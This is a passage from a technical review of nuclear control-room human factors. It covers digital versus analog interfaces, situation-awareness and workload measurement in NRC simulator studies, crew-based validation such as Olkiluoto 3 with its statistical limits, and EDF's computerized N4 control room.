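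The overview display partly restored what the crew had lost with the workstation. Eye tracking showed that the turbine operator looked more widely across the boards when the display was present, perhaps because it prompted checks of the analog gauges. The crew said they could read it from across the room, whereas they had to stand close to the ordinary digital screens. This helped the supervisor follow what the others were doing.

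Even so, the operators preferred the old analog system overall. The laboratory attributes this mainly to familiarity, since the operators' comments on the digital system were largely positive. They were less enthusiastic about the new system than their results would suggest, whereas operators using COPMA-II were more confident in that system than their results justified. A utility that relied on operator preference to choose an interface could therefore overrate or underrate the new one.

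### Where the benefits and costs fall

The benefits of digital interfaces are most convincing when designers know in advance what the operator will need. Turbine start-up follows a set order, so designers can put the right readings on one page and let software make the fine adjustments. On the old system, the turbine controls alone required two operators during start-up, leaving fewer people to watch the rest of the plant. A computerized procedure can also track the crew's current step and discourage skipped steps, although there is little evidence that it prevents serious errors.

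The drawbacks of digital workstations mostly affect tasks that nobody has specified, such as noticing that a gauge outside the current procedure has drifted. Operators may see the drift as they walk past an analog board. On a workstation they may need a reason to open the page, and a busy crew is less likely to go looking. This is a good reason to keep important readings permanently in view, even if software also presents them elsewhere, and to test crews on faults that the procedure does not lead them to.

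AI procedure assistants could also recommend which procedure or step to use. Watkins and colleagues expect advanced systems to behave more like collaborators than tools, and they call for research on whether operators can understand them and trust them to the right degree. They did not test such a system themselves; the automation in their experiments supported a fixed sequence of steps, and the researchers had planted its mistakes in advance. In the same series of sessions as the turbine study, Idaho National Laboratory also tried out a prototype that predicted equipment faults, but it was a diagnostic aid rather than a procedure assistant, and the laboratory did not consider it ready for immediate use in plants.

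The planted mistakes were also fairly easy for operators to check, such as a message that a valve was shut when it was open. If an assistant recommended the wrong procedure, it might give a plausible reason, and the crew would have to diagnose the fault themselves to notice the mistake. An assistant that chose procedures by diagnosing the fault could therefore remove the main advantage of symptom-based procedures.

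## Measuring situation awareness and workload in simulator studies

When Idaho National Laboratory compared analog and digital turbine controls, it found no significant difference in operators' situation awareness or workload. Researchers cannot measure either one directly. Instead, they question operators about the plant, ask them to rate their own workload, or record signals from the heart and brain. These methods often give conflicting results, so what a plant owner can conclude from the comparison depends partly on which methods the laboratory used.

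### Asking operators about the plant

The best-known test of situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), comes from military aviation. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, introduced it in 1988. The experimenter freezes the simulator without warning, blanks the displays and asks participants what they have noticed, what it means and what will happen next. The simulation then resumes, and the researchers check the answers against the simulator's records.

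Reactor operators need to know whether a pressure is rising or falling, and whether it should be. They rarely need to memorize its exact value, whereas pilots need to know their altitude. Hogg and colleagues at the Halden Reactor Project adapted SAGAT to operators' needs in 1995. In their Situation Awareness Control Room Inventory (SACRI), operators answer questions about how a reading has changed recently, how it compares with normal, and how it will develop over the next few minutes. For example, they might have to say whether the water level in the pressurizer has risen, fallen or stayed the same.

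An operator can follow trends and still misunderstand the plant. The crew at Three Mile Island knew that the pressurizer level was rising, so they would have correctly answered a question about its trend while the reactor was losing water. PASU, another Halden measure, covers safety functions and main systems. A question about whether the core had enough cooling water would have exposed the crew's mistake. Such questions can be harder to mark, because the simulator records the pressurizer level but an expert may have to decide whether a safety function was under threat.

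### Turning answers into a score

Researchers score SACRI using signal detection theory, which separates hits (reports of a change that really happened) from false alarms (reports of a change in a reading that stayed the same). They can't score it on hits alone, because an operator who reports a change every time will catch every real one.

Suppose an operator answers 20 questions. Ten of the readings have changed, and the operator reports eight of those changes. The other ten have stayed steady, but the operator reports a change in three of them. The hit rate H is 0.8 and the false-alarm rate F is 0.3. SACRI combines them in an index called A′ ("A prime"):

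A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) / (4H(1 − F))

Here the index is 0.5 + (0.5 × 1.5) / (4 × 0.8 × 0.7), or about 0.83, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect answers score 1. Statisticians call the index nonparametric because it doesn't assume that operators' impressions follow a bell curve.

With so few questions, the score is unstable. One more hit would raise it to 0.88, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of a better display. A′ also weights misses and false alarms equally. A second operator who reports seven of the ten real changes and raises two false alarms also scores 0.83, although missing a real change may be far more dangerous than reporting one that never happened.

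### Ratings and signals from the body

The NRC expects applicants to estimate workload in their task and staffing analyses. Most use the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), largely because earlier applicants did. After a task, operators rate six things from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they performed. The performance scale runs from good to poor, so a higher number is worse on every scale. The original method weights the six scales by how much each contributed to the workload, but many researchers average them without weights.

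Operators who fill in a workload form after a task may have forgotten its most demanding minutes. Instantaneous self-assessment (ISA) avoids this by having them rate their workload from 1 to 5 during the task, which interrupts them briefly. With the Bedford scale, which British researchers developed for test pilots, operators rate how much spare capacity they had. They first answer yes-or-no questions about whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable, and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. Their answers lead to a rating between 1, for insignificant workload, and 10, for a task they had to abandon.

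Physiological measures don't rely on the operator's opinion. Mental effort usually raises the heart rate and makes the intervals between beats more regular. Electrodes on the scalp record the brain's electrical activity, and near-infrared sensors on the forehead track blood oxygen at the front of the brain, which tends to rise with effort. Researchers compare each signal with its level during a few minutes of rest, because the signals vary widely between people. But talking and moving also affect the heart, and control-room operators often do both. The equipment is awkward too. In the NRC's tests with pairs of operators, only one of each pair could wear the forehead sensors, because the wires would have got in the other's way.

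### Students at desktops and touchscreens

The NRC and the University of Central Florida compared these workload measures in a series of experiments at the agency's Human Performance Test Facility. The first volume of *Systematic Human Performance Data Collection Using Nuclear Power Plant Simulator* (Hughes, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment with 152 students. After two hours of training, 81 used a mouse and two desktop monitors, on which they had to scroll and zoom to find the controls. The other 71 stood at a wall of eight touchscreens that showed a whole panel at once.

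Both groups followed a simplified procedure for a loss of all alternating-current power, as the students in Watkins and colleagues' experiments did. The procedure had four checking steps, four response steps and four detection steps. In the response steps, participants opened or closed a valve. In the detection steps, they watched one gauge for five minutes and responded to each of its 60 changes.

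| Measure | Desktop | Touchscreen |
|---|---|---|
| Average NASA-TLX rating | 40.5 | 30.9 |
| Change in heart-rate variability from rest | +0.8 | +13.4 |
| Change in blood oxygenation at the front of the brain from rest | −0.7 | +1.5 |
| Correct responses to gauge changes | 65% | 48% |
| Correct valve operations | 60% | 28% |

Students who used touchscreens rated their workload lower, but their brain oxygenation suggested they were working harder, and they made more mistakes. Dickerson and Hughes Green (*Touchscreen Ergonomic Considerations*, vol. 5, 2025) concluded from this and later data that both students and operators underestimate their workload compared with physiological measures.

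If that is right, it is a serious problem for an industry that relies on NASA-TLX. But the physiological measures did not agree with one another. Compared with the desktop students, the touchscreen students had more variable heart rates and lower heart rates relative to rest, both signs of less workload. The physiological measures contradict the students' ratings only if the heart data are set aside. The ISA ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

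The gap in NASA-TLX ratings is also probably smaller than the first volume reports. Hughes, Lin and colleagues (2023) reanalysed data from the same students in the third volume, *Supplemental Exploratory Analyses of Sensitivity of Workload Measures*, and their figures average about 36 for the desktop and 31 for the touchscreen. The first volume's desktop average was 40.5, and the difference seems to come from the performance scale. Reversing that scale for the desktop group alone reproduces the 40.5 almost exactly, so the researchers probably scored it backwards for that group. The touchscreen students still gave lower ratings, but by 5 points rather than 9.5.

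The two groups also differed in more than their screens. The laboratory had room for only one set-up at a time, so the researchers tested all the desktop students before any of the touchscreen students. One group sat while the other stood, bent and reached, which could have changed the signals by itself. The performance gap, at least, is large and fits earlier research in which people were less accurate with touchscreens than with a mouse. Some of the gap probably reflects missed touches more than mental overload, because students could line up a mouse pointer before clicking but learned where a finger had landed only after touching the screen.

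Dickerson and Hughes Green looked at where those touches went wrong. In the detection steps, students needed more attempts to use controls on the lower screens, where they had to bend and look down, than on screens near shoulder height. Former operators tended to need more attempts above shoulder height, but this difference was not statistically significant. Nobody had recorded the participants' heights, and the experiments were not designed to test the effect of control position.

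The result still matters because some plants want to use large touchscreens as simulators for training and licence examinations. If a candidate fails to open a valve on one, the examiner may not be able to tell whether the candidate lacked knowledge or just missed the button.

### Former operators at touchscreens and hard panels

The facility's other experiments used former operators of commercial or naval reactors. The second volume, *Comparing Operator Workload and Performance Between Digitized and Analog Simulated Environments* (Hughes, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2023), compared 18 of them using touchscreens with 30 using the hard panels of a training simulator from a closed plant. The 18 touchscreen users appear to be the same people as in a separate study in the first volume, so they count only once as evidence.

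The former operators gave higher ISA workload ratings on the hard panels, and their brains' electrical activity changed more. However, they rated their frustration higher on the touchscreens, at 35 out of 100 compared with 18 on the panels. Brain oxygenation did not differ significantly between the two.

None of this shows which interface is harder to use. The simulators represented different plants, and the procedure had 69 steps on the hard panels but only 48 on the touchscreens. The hard-panel group was also about ten years older on average. The old simulator could not record what operators did with the controls, so the researchers could compare only how well the operators communicated.

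The fifth volume describes these operators inconsistently. It states that they rated workload lower on the hard panels, but only their frustration ratings were lower there, and their ISA ratings were higher. It also reports significantly higher brain oxygenation on the touchscreens during detection, although the second volume had found no effect of the simulator. The claim that people underestimate the work of using a touchscreen therefore rests mainly on one signal in one group of students. The claim is worth testing again, and the NRC has planned a direct comparison with operators, but the evidence is too weak to justify discarding the ratings.

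### Which measures respond to a harder task

Researchers can also judge a measure by whether it responds when the task gets harder. In the third volume, Hughes and colleagues compared detection with checking in four groups. They expressed each difference as Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Positive values below mean the measure was higher during detection.

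| Participants and interface | NASA-TLX | Heart rate | Brain oxygenation, right side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 students, desktop | 0.22 | −0.42 | 0.53 |
| 71 students, touchscreen | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 18 former operators, touchscreen | 0.93 | 0.12 | 1.11 |
| 30 former operators, hard panels | Not available | −0.41 | 0.40 |

NASA-TLX scores and brain oxygenation rose during detection in every group for which the researchers had both measures. Heart rate rose in two groups and fell in the other two, so using it as the only measure of workload would be risky. The oxygenation figures for the former operators come from one person in each pair, with nine on the touchscreens and at most 15 on the panels.

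The agreement between NASA-TLX and oxygenation offers some reassurance to companies that use NASA-TLX. But the researchers had no independent proof that detection was the hardest task. Students gave checking the highest ISA ratings, perhaps because the steps came faster. The brain's electrical activity usually increased less during detection than during checking, and the researchers suggested that operators' minds had wandered. They may be right, but if a rise in one signal and a smaller rise in another both count as signs of a demanding task, almost no result could count against the theory.

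### Students in place of operators

Licensed operators are scarce and busy, and 18 people are too few to detect modest differences, but a university can supply 150 students. The researchers simplified the work for students by cutting one panel from 197 instruments and controls to 113 and using short codes as labels. They argue that a student on the simpler panel faces roughly the same mental demands as an operator on the full one.

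The results partly support this. Both students and former operators gave detection the highest NASA-TLX ratings, but the gap between detection and checking on touchscreens was much larger for the former operators. Students rated checking 30 and detection 34 on average, while former operators rated them 11 and 29. Experience seems to make checking feel much easier but to help far less with detection, which involves watching a gauge. A designer who had tested only students would have underestimated how much more demanding detection feels than checking to an experienced operator.

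Brain oxygenation rose by broadly similar amounts in both groups, although the operators rated their workload lower. Hughes and colleagues suggest that NASA-TLX may be detecting a real benefit of experience, or that experienced people may lose awareness of how hard they are working. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and the data are not sufficient to distinguish between them.

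The paper also argues that students are feasible stand-ins for operators because the two groups' ratings overlap in range. This is weak evidence, because a small group of operators produces a wide range that will overlap with almost any other. I would be more persuaded by a study that defined in advance how large a difference would matter and then ruled out a difference of that size.

Students are a reasonable choice for testing whether people can find a control or hit a button. They can't show whether a crew would recognize an unfamiliar fault, because they don't know how the plant should behave. SACRI would make little sense with them for the same reason, since they could report that a pressure was falling but not whether it was abnormal. None of these four experiments measured situation awareness.

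### Freezes, outcomes and pass marks

Critics of SAGAT and SACRI object that freezing the simulator interrupts the work being studied. Operators also learn what kind of question to expect and may start watching trends they would otherwise ignore. Endsley tested the first objection with fighter pilots and found that they performed about as well in trials with freezes as in those without. Reactors usually change more slowly than air combat, so a short pause may do even less harm. The effect of expecting questions is harder to rule out, but it matters less when researchers compare two interfaces, because both crews expect the same questions.

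Blanking the displays during questions also makes it a test of memory. An operator who knows where to find a reading may not need to remember it. The Situation Present Assessment Method instead leaves the displays on and times the answers, so operators can score well by knowing where to look. But it adds a task while the operator is still running the plant, and a slow answer may only mean that the operator was busy.

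The NRC's experiments can't show whether good scores lead to safe plants, which matters more to a plant owner. In the student experiment, the researchers scripted the plant's behaviour, so nothing the students did could save or damage it. The students who used touchscreens rated their workload lower but made more errors, which is a reason not to use such ratings to predict performance.

Defenders reply that workload and situation awareness measures are meant to detect differences that outcomes don't show. Trained crews nearly always bring a simulated plant to a safe state, so outcomes alone rarely separate a good interface from a mediocre one. Two crews might finish in the same time, one with attention to spare and the other barely coping, and the second would be in trouble if another pump failed. This is a good argument for measuring workload alongside performance, but not for accepting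 a low workload score when performance is poor.

Even a valid measure has no natural pass mark. An A′ of 0.83 could reflect an excellent crew facing subtle changes or a careless one facing obvious changes, and a researcher can raise the score by asking easier questions. On touchscreens, both students and former operators would have met an average NASA-TLX limit of 35 for detection, despite their very different levels of experience. The Bedford scale comes closest to providing a threshold because participants rate directly whether the workload was tolerable, but the result still depends on their own judgement.

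Evaluators usually judge situation awareness and workload scores by comparing the new control room with the old one, using the same crews and scenarios. This works for a plant that is replacing its panels, if the old room was good enough. Designers of a new kind of reactor have no old room for comparison, so they must either defend a limit chosen in advance or use the scores only to find tasks that need a closer look.

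### Predicting situation awareness from data

Some researchers hope to avoid freezing the simulator by training a model to estimate situation awareness from eye movements and other signals. Zhou, Yang and de Winter (2022) did this for drivers taking over from an automated car, using eye tracking and the drivers' own reports. Their predictions correlated at about 0.72 with measured situation awareness, so they accounted for roughly half of the variation between cases. That is useful for research, but too imprecise to decide whether a particular operator understands the plant.

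Such a model learns to predict a test score, so it has the same weaknesses as the test. It may also learn which scenarios are hard instead of which operators are confused, unless its developers check it on new scenarios as well as new people. The heart-rate results from the NRC's experiments suggest that a model trained on students at desktops could learn that a falling heart rate accompanies detection, and then be wrong about students at touchscreens. For now, these models look most useful for picking out moments in a simulator session for researchers to discuss with the crew afterwards.

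## Validating the whole control room with operating crews

Workload and situation awareness scores matter most near the end of a project, when real crews run the finished control room on a simulator. In this integrated system validation (ISV), the testers give each crew realistic scenarios and compare its performance with criteria they chose beforehand. In the NRC's review model, the applicant first checks the parts of the interface against the task analysis and the design guidelines. ISV then tests whether those parts, the procedures and the people work together, at a point when changing any of them is expensive.

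### From a list of conditions to a scenario

Nobody can test every event a plant might face, so the applicant tests a sample. The NRC wants the sample to vary in the state of the plant, the tasks the crew must do, and the circumstances that make people perform badly. Plant states run from start-up and refuelling to severe accidents, and include a common-cause failure, in which one fault, such as a software error, disables several redundant channels at once.

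The tasks include every important human action and some problems that the procedures don't fully cover. The NRC's example is a steam generator tube rupture in which the radiation monitors that normally reveal the leak have failed. The remaining signs are small changes in pressure and level that could have other causes, so the crew has to reason from its knowledge of the plant. The tests also cover difficult circumstances, such as fatigue, poor lighting and a sudden rush of work after a quiet spell. The NRC wants some situations designed to provoke errors, so that testers can see whether the crew recovers.

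One scenario can cover several of these. In the feed-and-bleed example, whose details are again illustrative, the testers might begin with a quiet shift, then cut off feedwater while one flow reading is wrong and the supervisor is on the phone to the grid operator. A script sets the starting state, the timing of each failure, the caller's likely answers and when the trial ends.

The NRC warns applicants not to fill the sample with scenarios that are easy to run, familiar from training or almost certain to go well. Applicants who must keep to a construction schedule have good reason to choose such scenarios.

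### Testers, simulators and crews

The testers must never have belonged to the design team, although they may work for the same company. Even independent testers can influence the result, for example by giving a crew subtle hints or scoring it generously. The operators may also try harder because someone is watching. Applicants therefore use standard briefings and written test procedures, and run a pilot test with people who will not take part in the real trials.

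The simulator has to reproduce the whole interface, including controls that the scenario doesn't require, because an operator might reach for one by mistake. Its readings should come from an accurate model of the plant and arrive with the same delays as the real ones. Lighting, noise and temperature should match those in the real control room. The applicant has to confirm all this before the first trial.

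The crews should consist of licensed operators, not instructors or engineers, with a realistic spread of age and experience. The applicant may not choose crews because they perform well, or use anyone who took part in earlier evaluations. Operators train on the new interface until their performance stops improving, but do not rehearse the test scenarios. Some trials use the smallest crew the plant would allow on shift.

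Each crew should face a similar range of scenarios, in varying order. The NRC advises against assigning scenarios at random, since randomization removes bias only when there are many crews. With only four or five crews, one could easily get all the hard scenarios.

### Pass marks and discrepancies

The applicant must label every measure as either pass/fail, used to judge whether the design is acceptable, or diagnostic, used to help explain why a crew did well or badly. For feed and bleed, opening the relief valve in time could be pass/fail, while the number of wrong screens an operator opened before that could be diagnostic.

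The applicant also has to say where each criterion comes from. The NRC recognizes four bases:

| Basis | What testers compare performance with | Illustrative criterion for feed and bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | A limit from engineering analysis | The crew opens the valve within the 22 minutes available |
| Benchmark | One existing system already judged acceptable | The crew takes no longer than crews in the old control room |
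| Norm | Many earlier systems | Workload is no higher than is usual at similar plants |
| Expert judgment | A standard set by specialists | The supervisor keeps the crew informed, in the instructors' opinion |

A requirement is usually the firmest basis for an acceptance criterion because its time limit comes from how the plant behaves. A benchmark based on the old control room carries over any weaknesses that room had, and a norm needs comparable data from many plants. Expert judgment can cover things that nobody has quantified, such as teamwork, but experts may disagree.

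When a crew misses a criterion, the applicant records a human engineering discrepancy. The applicant must resolve discrepancies from pass/fail measures before the design can be accepted. It must also fix lesser discrepancies that might affect safety, or justify leaving them uncorrected. Several minor faults in one system can add up to a serious one, and a few wrong labels may mean there are others. The applicant normally checks a fix with the method that found the fault, so fixing a fault found in ISV can require bringing the crews back.

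The NRC also expects a margin of error, because real crews may vary more than the tested ones. The applicant has to report the limits of the test. For example, shutting down a simulated reactor loses no money, whereas a crew at a real plant may feel pressure to keep the reactor running.

### When the simulator is at fault

A discrepancy is evidence of a problem in the control room only if the simulator did not cause it, and the cause can be hard to determine. *Human Performance Test Facility Volume 7* (Dickerson, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) compared a simulator with physical panels to a "glass top", which shows pictures of the same panels on touchscreens. Glass tops interest companies that want to restart closed plants, because these companies may not be able to build a full physical replica before their first operator examinations. Two crews of three NRC instructors ran two accident scenarios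 on the physical panels, then repeated them on the glass top the next day.

On the glass-top simulator, a virtual button for the water level in a steam generator stuck after the operator let go. The software kept changing the level until the simulated plant tripped. Nothing on the screen showed that the button was stuck, and the researchers think that similar faults with smaller effects could have gone unnoticed. Several times the graphics froze while the plant simulation kept running. The simulator's log would look normal when this happened, so an operator who acted on the frozen readings would appear to have made a mistake.

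Glare was another problem, despite an anti-glare coating. Turning off the room lights helped the operators somewhat, but reflections then hid their actions from the examiner.

A glass-top simulator can also make a control room seem easier to operate than it is. The knob for steam generator level was awkward on the hard panel, so the simulator's developers had added a virtual button beside it. This was the button that stuck, but when it worked, it gave operators an easier control than the hard panel had. A validation on that simulator could therefore have approved the knob when it should have been rejected.

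The instructors rated the usability of the hard panels at 77 out of 100 and the glass top at 41, against an industrial average of about 68. Their frustration ratings rose from 10 on the hard panels to 45 on the glass top in one scenario, and from 19 to 47 in the other. There were only six instructors, and they knew the hard panels better, which may have widened the gap. But they had already worked through each scenario before repeating it on the glass top, which should have made it easier. The stuck button and frozen graphics matter whatever the sample size, because one such fault can spoil a trial. The researchers suggest preparing spare scenarios for examinations and possibly having someone watch only for simulator faults, and both precautions would suit ISV too.

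### Six crews at Olkiluoto 3

Olkiluoto 3, a large Finnish reactor, has a fully digital control room. Each operator has eight screens. Three large displays show the state of the whole plant, and conventional panels serve as a backup. The supplier, a consortium of Areva and Siemens, arranged a final validation in 2019 by two German consultancies, to keep it independent. In *Human Factors Assessment of a New Control Room System*, Leitner and Miller (2022) describe how their firms carried out the validation, so they are assessing their own method.

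The team wrote four scenarios: one of normal operation, one of abnormal operation and two emergencies. It added complications such as smoke in the control room, a failure of the electronic operating manual and calls from plant management. Six licensed crews ran two scenarios each, and three crews ran each scenario. The twelve trials took place one per day, and each was planned to last three to six hours. The crews did not know which scenarios they would get, and they promised in writing not to discuss them with colleagues.

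Every trial had the same three success criteria: no unexpected escalation of the event, no damage to major equipment, and no significant delay caused by the crew. Each scenario had three to five more, such as reaching 25 percent power on time or managing without the backup panels. Observers also compared the crew's behaviour with what was expected at four to eight critical points.

The rule was that no crew should leave a high-severity error undetected and uncorrected, so an error did not automatically count as a failure. For less serious errors, the team judged afterwards whether the number was acceptable, given the length and type of the scenario. A fixed limit would have been more objective, but it would have treated a missed step in an emergency like one in a routine start-up.

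Workload was easy to measure. Every 20 minutes a loudspeaker prompted the operators to rate their spare capacity on the Bedford scale, and they did so within seconds while the scenario continued.

Measuring situation awareness caused the most trouble. The team listened to the crews' briefings and status reports. They also froze the simulator three times per trial and sent the operators to another room, where they answered questions on tablets about their own and their colleagues' next tasks. The operators also had to identify which three of six listed plant readings mattered for the next decision.

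Operators interpreted "next task" differently. One might answer "power increase up to 5%" and another "open valve No. 1". Both answers were correct, but the team could not tell whether the operators understood the work the same way. Freezing the simulator slightly later could also change the right answers. Better wording would probably fix the ambiguity, but the timing problem is harder because crews work at different speeds and can be at different steps at the same moment.

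The team judged a crew's situation awareness acceptable if at least one member understood the state of the plant and could act on it. This criterion is lenient, because an operator who understands a fault may still have to convince the others.

One scenario, in which a phone call was supposed to lead the crew to evacuate the control room, was not realistic enough. Some crews wanted to leave almost at once and others did not want to leave at all, partly because they could not judge how dangerous the imaginary threat was. Their decisions are therefore weak evidence of what they would do in a real fire.

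Leitner and Miller call the combination of methods very successful, apart from the problems with situation awareness. The Finnish regulator used the results when judging whether the plant was ready to operate. Leitner and Miller published the study's design and lessons but no scores, so outsiders cannot tell how many criteria the crews met or how close they came to missing others.

### What twelve successes would prove

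Suppose that twelve crews, each independent of the others, ran one trial each and all of them passed. This is a hypothetical result, not the one at Olkiluoto. If each trial has a probability *p* of failure, the chance that all twelve succeed is (1 − *p*)¹². The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still occur 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹² = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

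If a control room passed all twelve trials, the testers could say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate was below about 22 percent. A control room that failed one trial in ten on average would still have a 28 percent chance of passing all twelve.

| Independent trials, all successful | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

The first row matters because each scenario at Olkiluoto was due to run only three times. Showing a failure rate below 1 percent would take about 60 working weeks at one trial a day, with each of six crews running about 50 trials.

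These failure rates apply once a demanding event has begun. Such events are rare, so a bound of 22 percent does not mean a one-in-five chance of an accident, but it is still loose for a crew that may be the last line of defence.

Testing the same crews more than once loosens the upper bound. A crew with a good supervisor is likely to pass both of its trials, so its second success adds less information than a success by a new crew would. If the second success added nothing, six crews with two trials each would provide six independent results, and the upper bound would rise from 22 to 39 percent. The actual bound would lie between these two figures, depending on how much crews differ.

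Crews at one plant also share their training and procedures, so they may share a misconception, as operators did when they trusted pressurizer level at Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse. A hundred crews could have handled a loss of feedwater perfectly without revealing that mistake if the relief valve had closed properly each time. The calculation assumes that the test scenarios represent the events that matter, and repeating the same scenarios does not support that assumption.

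### The dispute over "reasonable confidence"

In February 2015, 28 specialists met in Charlotte, North Carolina, to discuss how a validation could provide "reasonable confidence" in a control room. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Human Factors Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2017) contains the proceedings. The organizers concluded that ordinary hypothesis testing doesn't work for judging a whole design, but the participants did not agree on what should replace it.

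Robert Fuld of Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, argued that validation can test a design's strength but can't prove it adequate, because a failed trial proves that the design is not yet adequate, while a successful one shows only that it has survived so far. He concluded that confidence should come from careful preparation and correcting faults along the way, rather than from accumulating successful trials. He wanted a small number of pass/fail criteria based on safety limits, and as wide a variety of diagnostic measures as possible.

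Gyrd Skraaning of the Halden Reactor Project thought that checking off criteria was not enough to decide whether a control room passes validation. He believed that the team must weigh the results for every crew, scenario and measure, including those that conflict, much as a court weighs evidence, and that no formula can do this for them.

Fuld and Skraaning would differ over a case in which every crew starts feed and bleed in time but two supervisors misunderstand why the feedwater failed. Under Fuld's criteria, the design passes and the designers use the misunderstanding to improve it. Skraaning's approach allows the team to count the misunderstanding against the design, because it might be disastrous in another event. This approach makes better use of scarce trials, but it also gives a team under pressure more room to explain away bad results. A sensible compromise is to fail the design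 if a safety limit is missed, whatever else the team found, but to require more than meeting every limit for it to pass.

Participants also disagreed about how to interpret a single failure. In a paper that the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency published with the proceedings, T. Elsner argued that every crew must meet every criterion. Elsner reasoned that if the criteria are valid, one failure is evidence of unsafe operation, and statistics are neither necessary nor permissible. After a failure, Elsner would require redesigning only the area that the scenario represents. Some participants in the workshop discussions, however, regarded a single failure as an aberration if it was not part of a pattern.

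Twelve trials are too few to reveal much of a pattern. One failure among twelve independent trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 22 to 34 percent, so a team should not dismiss it without finding the cause. The team also should not assume the design is at fault, since the cause might be a stuck button on the simulator.

One problem is that people interpret "reasonable confidence" differently. Alice Salway of the Canadian nuclear regulator collected more than a dozen interpretations in an informal poll, and only a few were statistical. She pointed out that a vendor wants to show it has fulfilled its contract, while the buyer wants to know that the system will work with its own staff. The regulator wants evidence that the design meets the rules, and usually sees only a sample of the results.

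Workshop participants did not agree on how many crews validation needs. Pedro Trueba Alonso of Tecnatom, a Spanish engineering company, suggested three or four. Seven crews normally run a unit, so four would be more than half. Judging the sample by that share treats the plant's present operators as the whole population, which is reasonable for testing whether they can use the new screens. It does not account for the chance that a crew will perform worse on another day, or for the operators who will replace them over the life of the plant.

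Emilie Roth, a specialist in cognitive engineering, proposed getting more out of each trial by testing "edge cases", situations that push a crew's ability to diagnose, plan or work together close to its limit. Some participants objected that one could invent endless extreme events, and that a vendor might not be able to afford the changes they would require. They also doubted that a crew's success in an extreme event would guarantee success in ordinary ones. These objections are fair, but edge cases are the most promising way to expose a misconception that all the crews share. A test could mix them with more typical events.

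Better evidence may be available after a plant opens, because operators produce data when they take licence examinations, practise emergencies and deal with real faults. Some participants knew of nobody who had compared such data with the earlier validation results. Without that comparison, there is little direct evidence of how well ISV predicts performance in the plant.

### Testing in stages

Many participants wanted to begin validating before the design was finished. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Multi-Stage Validation of Nuclear Power Plant Control Room Designs and Modifications* (2019) develops this idea into a series of linked tests, each with its own objective, method and result. For feed and bleed, operators might first talk through the procedure in front of a mock-up, then try the emergency cooling screens on a partial simulator. Finally, a full crew would handle the event in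 the complete control room. The designers of South Korea's APR1400 reactor planned eight preliminary validations before the final one, starting in 1998.

Early tests find faults while they are still cheap to fix, and they cover far more scenarios than a few weeks of ISV can. But a team cannot simply add up trials from different stages, because the interface changes between them. Twelve successes on an early version and twelve on the final one do not count as 24 successes on the final one. An early draft of the agency's proposal would have combined data from different stages. Outside experts doubted that this was technically sound, and the final version combines the conclusions of each stage instead. Staging makes a good final design more likely, but it does not add trials to the final test.

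Testing during development also puts the testers' independence at risk. Testers who report faults to the designers for several years and help choose the solutions will end up partly testing their own work. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists the boundary between design and validation among the main challenges. The NRC treats tests during development as part of design and excludes their participants from the final validation, so a plant with seven crews could run short of eligible operators.

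### Building a case from the evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a plant or activity is safe, with evidence for each claim. Leena Norros and Jari Laarni of VTT, a Finnish research centre, proposed organizing validation results similarly, into requirements, arguments and evidence. Norros drew on work done in stages at Loviisa, a Finnish plant where VTT had carried out a preliminary validation of changes to the control room and its instrumentation.

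In the feed-and-bleed example, the requirement would be that any crew can start cooling in the time available. The evidence might be that three crews did so, that the task analysis predicted they would need 14 of the 22 minutes available, and that the designers had corrected a confusing label after an earlier test. The argument would have to include reasons why these results should hold for other crews and for other ways of losing feedwater. If one crew took 20 minutes, the argument would also have to account for that. Three successes alone are compatible with a failure rate as high as 63 percent, so most of the confidence would have to come from the analysis and the earlier tests.

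Salway describes a Canadian non-power reactor whose operator could not carry out an ISV until the new system was in place. The regulator's staff let the reactor start up before the ISV because the evidence from the design work was consistent and both they and the operator judged the risk to be low. This is harder to defend for a power reactor, where an ISV can reveal problems that appear only when everything runs together.

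A safety case sets out the reasoning, so a reviewer can challenge a particular step instead of arguing about the overall verdict. But the company that writes it wants approval, and a well-written case can make weak evidence look strong. Skraaning compared the safety case to a court case, and participants at the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's workshop noticed that it lacks the opponent each side has in court. A regulator that relies on safety cases therefore needs someone whose job is to look for evidence that the control room is unsafe.

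## Computerized control rooms in service in France and Korea

The French utility EDF runs four reactors from fully computerized control rooms, two at Chooz near the Belgian border and two at Civaux in western France. South Korea has run reactors of its APR1400 design from similar control rooms since 2016. Much of the French evidence comes from working plants. EDF's own account is favourable, while the regulators' reports deal mainly with what went wrong. The Korean evidence comes from training simulators and, unlike EDF's account, includes error rates.

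### How EDF designed its N4 control room

EDF connected the four reactors of its N4 series to the grid between August 1996 and December 1999. In *Feedback from computerized plants*, Poizat (2004), who once headed EDF's control-systems division, called their control system a world first because it was fully computerized, including the procedures for normal operation and accidents.

The project began in the early 1980s as a response to Three Mile Island. *La salle de commande du palier N4*, by the EDF engineers Peyrouton, Guillas and Nougaret, explains the main choices. EDF wanted operators to sit at the same screens in every situation, so it rejected separate workstations for normal running and accidents. It also rejected a hybrid room, partly because it saw no clear way to divide the controls between screens and panels.

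The room has four identical workstations. Two are for the operators, and two are for supervisors or the safety engineer, who can normally only observe. Each workstation has three graphic screens, three touchscreens and four alarm screens. A large wall display shows the main readings and the state of the safety systems. If the computers fail, the whole crew moves to an auxiliary panel with conventional controls and uses paper procedures.

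For the operators' screens, EDF's engineers drew about 800 control pages, each grouping the readings and commands for one task, and about 4,000 procedure pages. Another 10,000 technical sheets, one for each sensor, valve or other device, help operators work out why a device has failed or will not move. The symbol for a valve shows its actual state, unlike the valve light at Three Mile Island, which showed only the last command.

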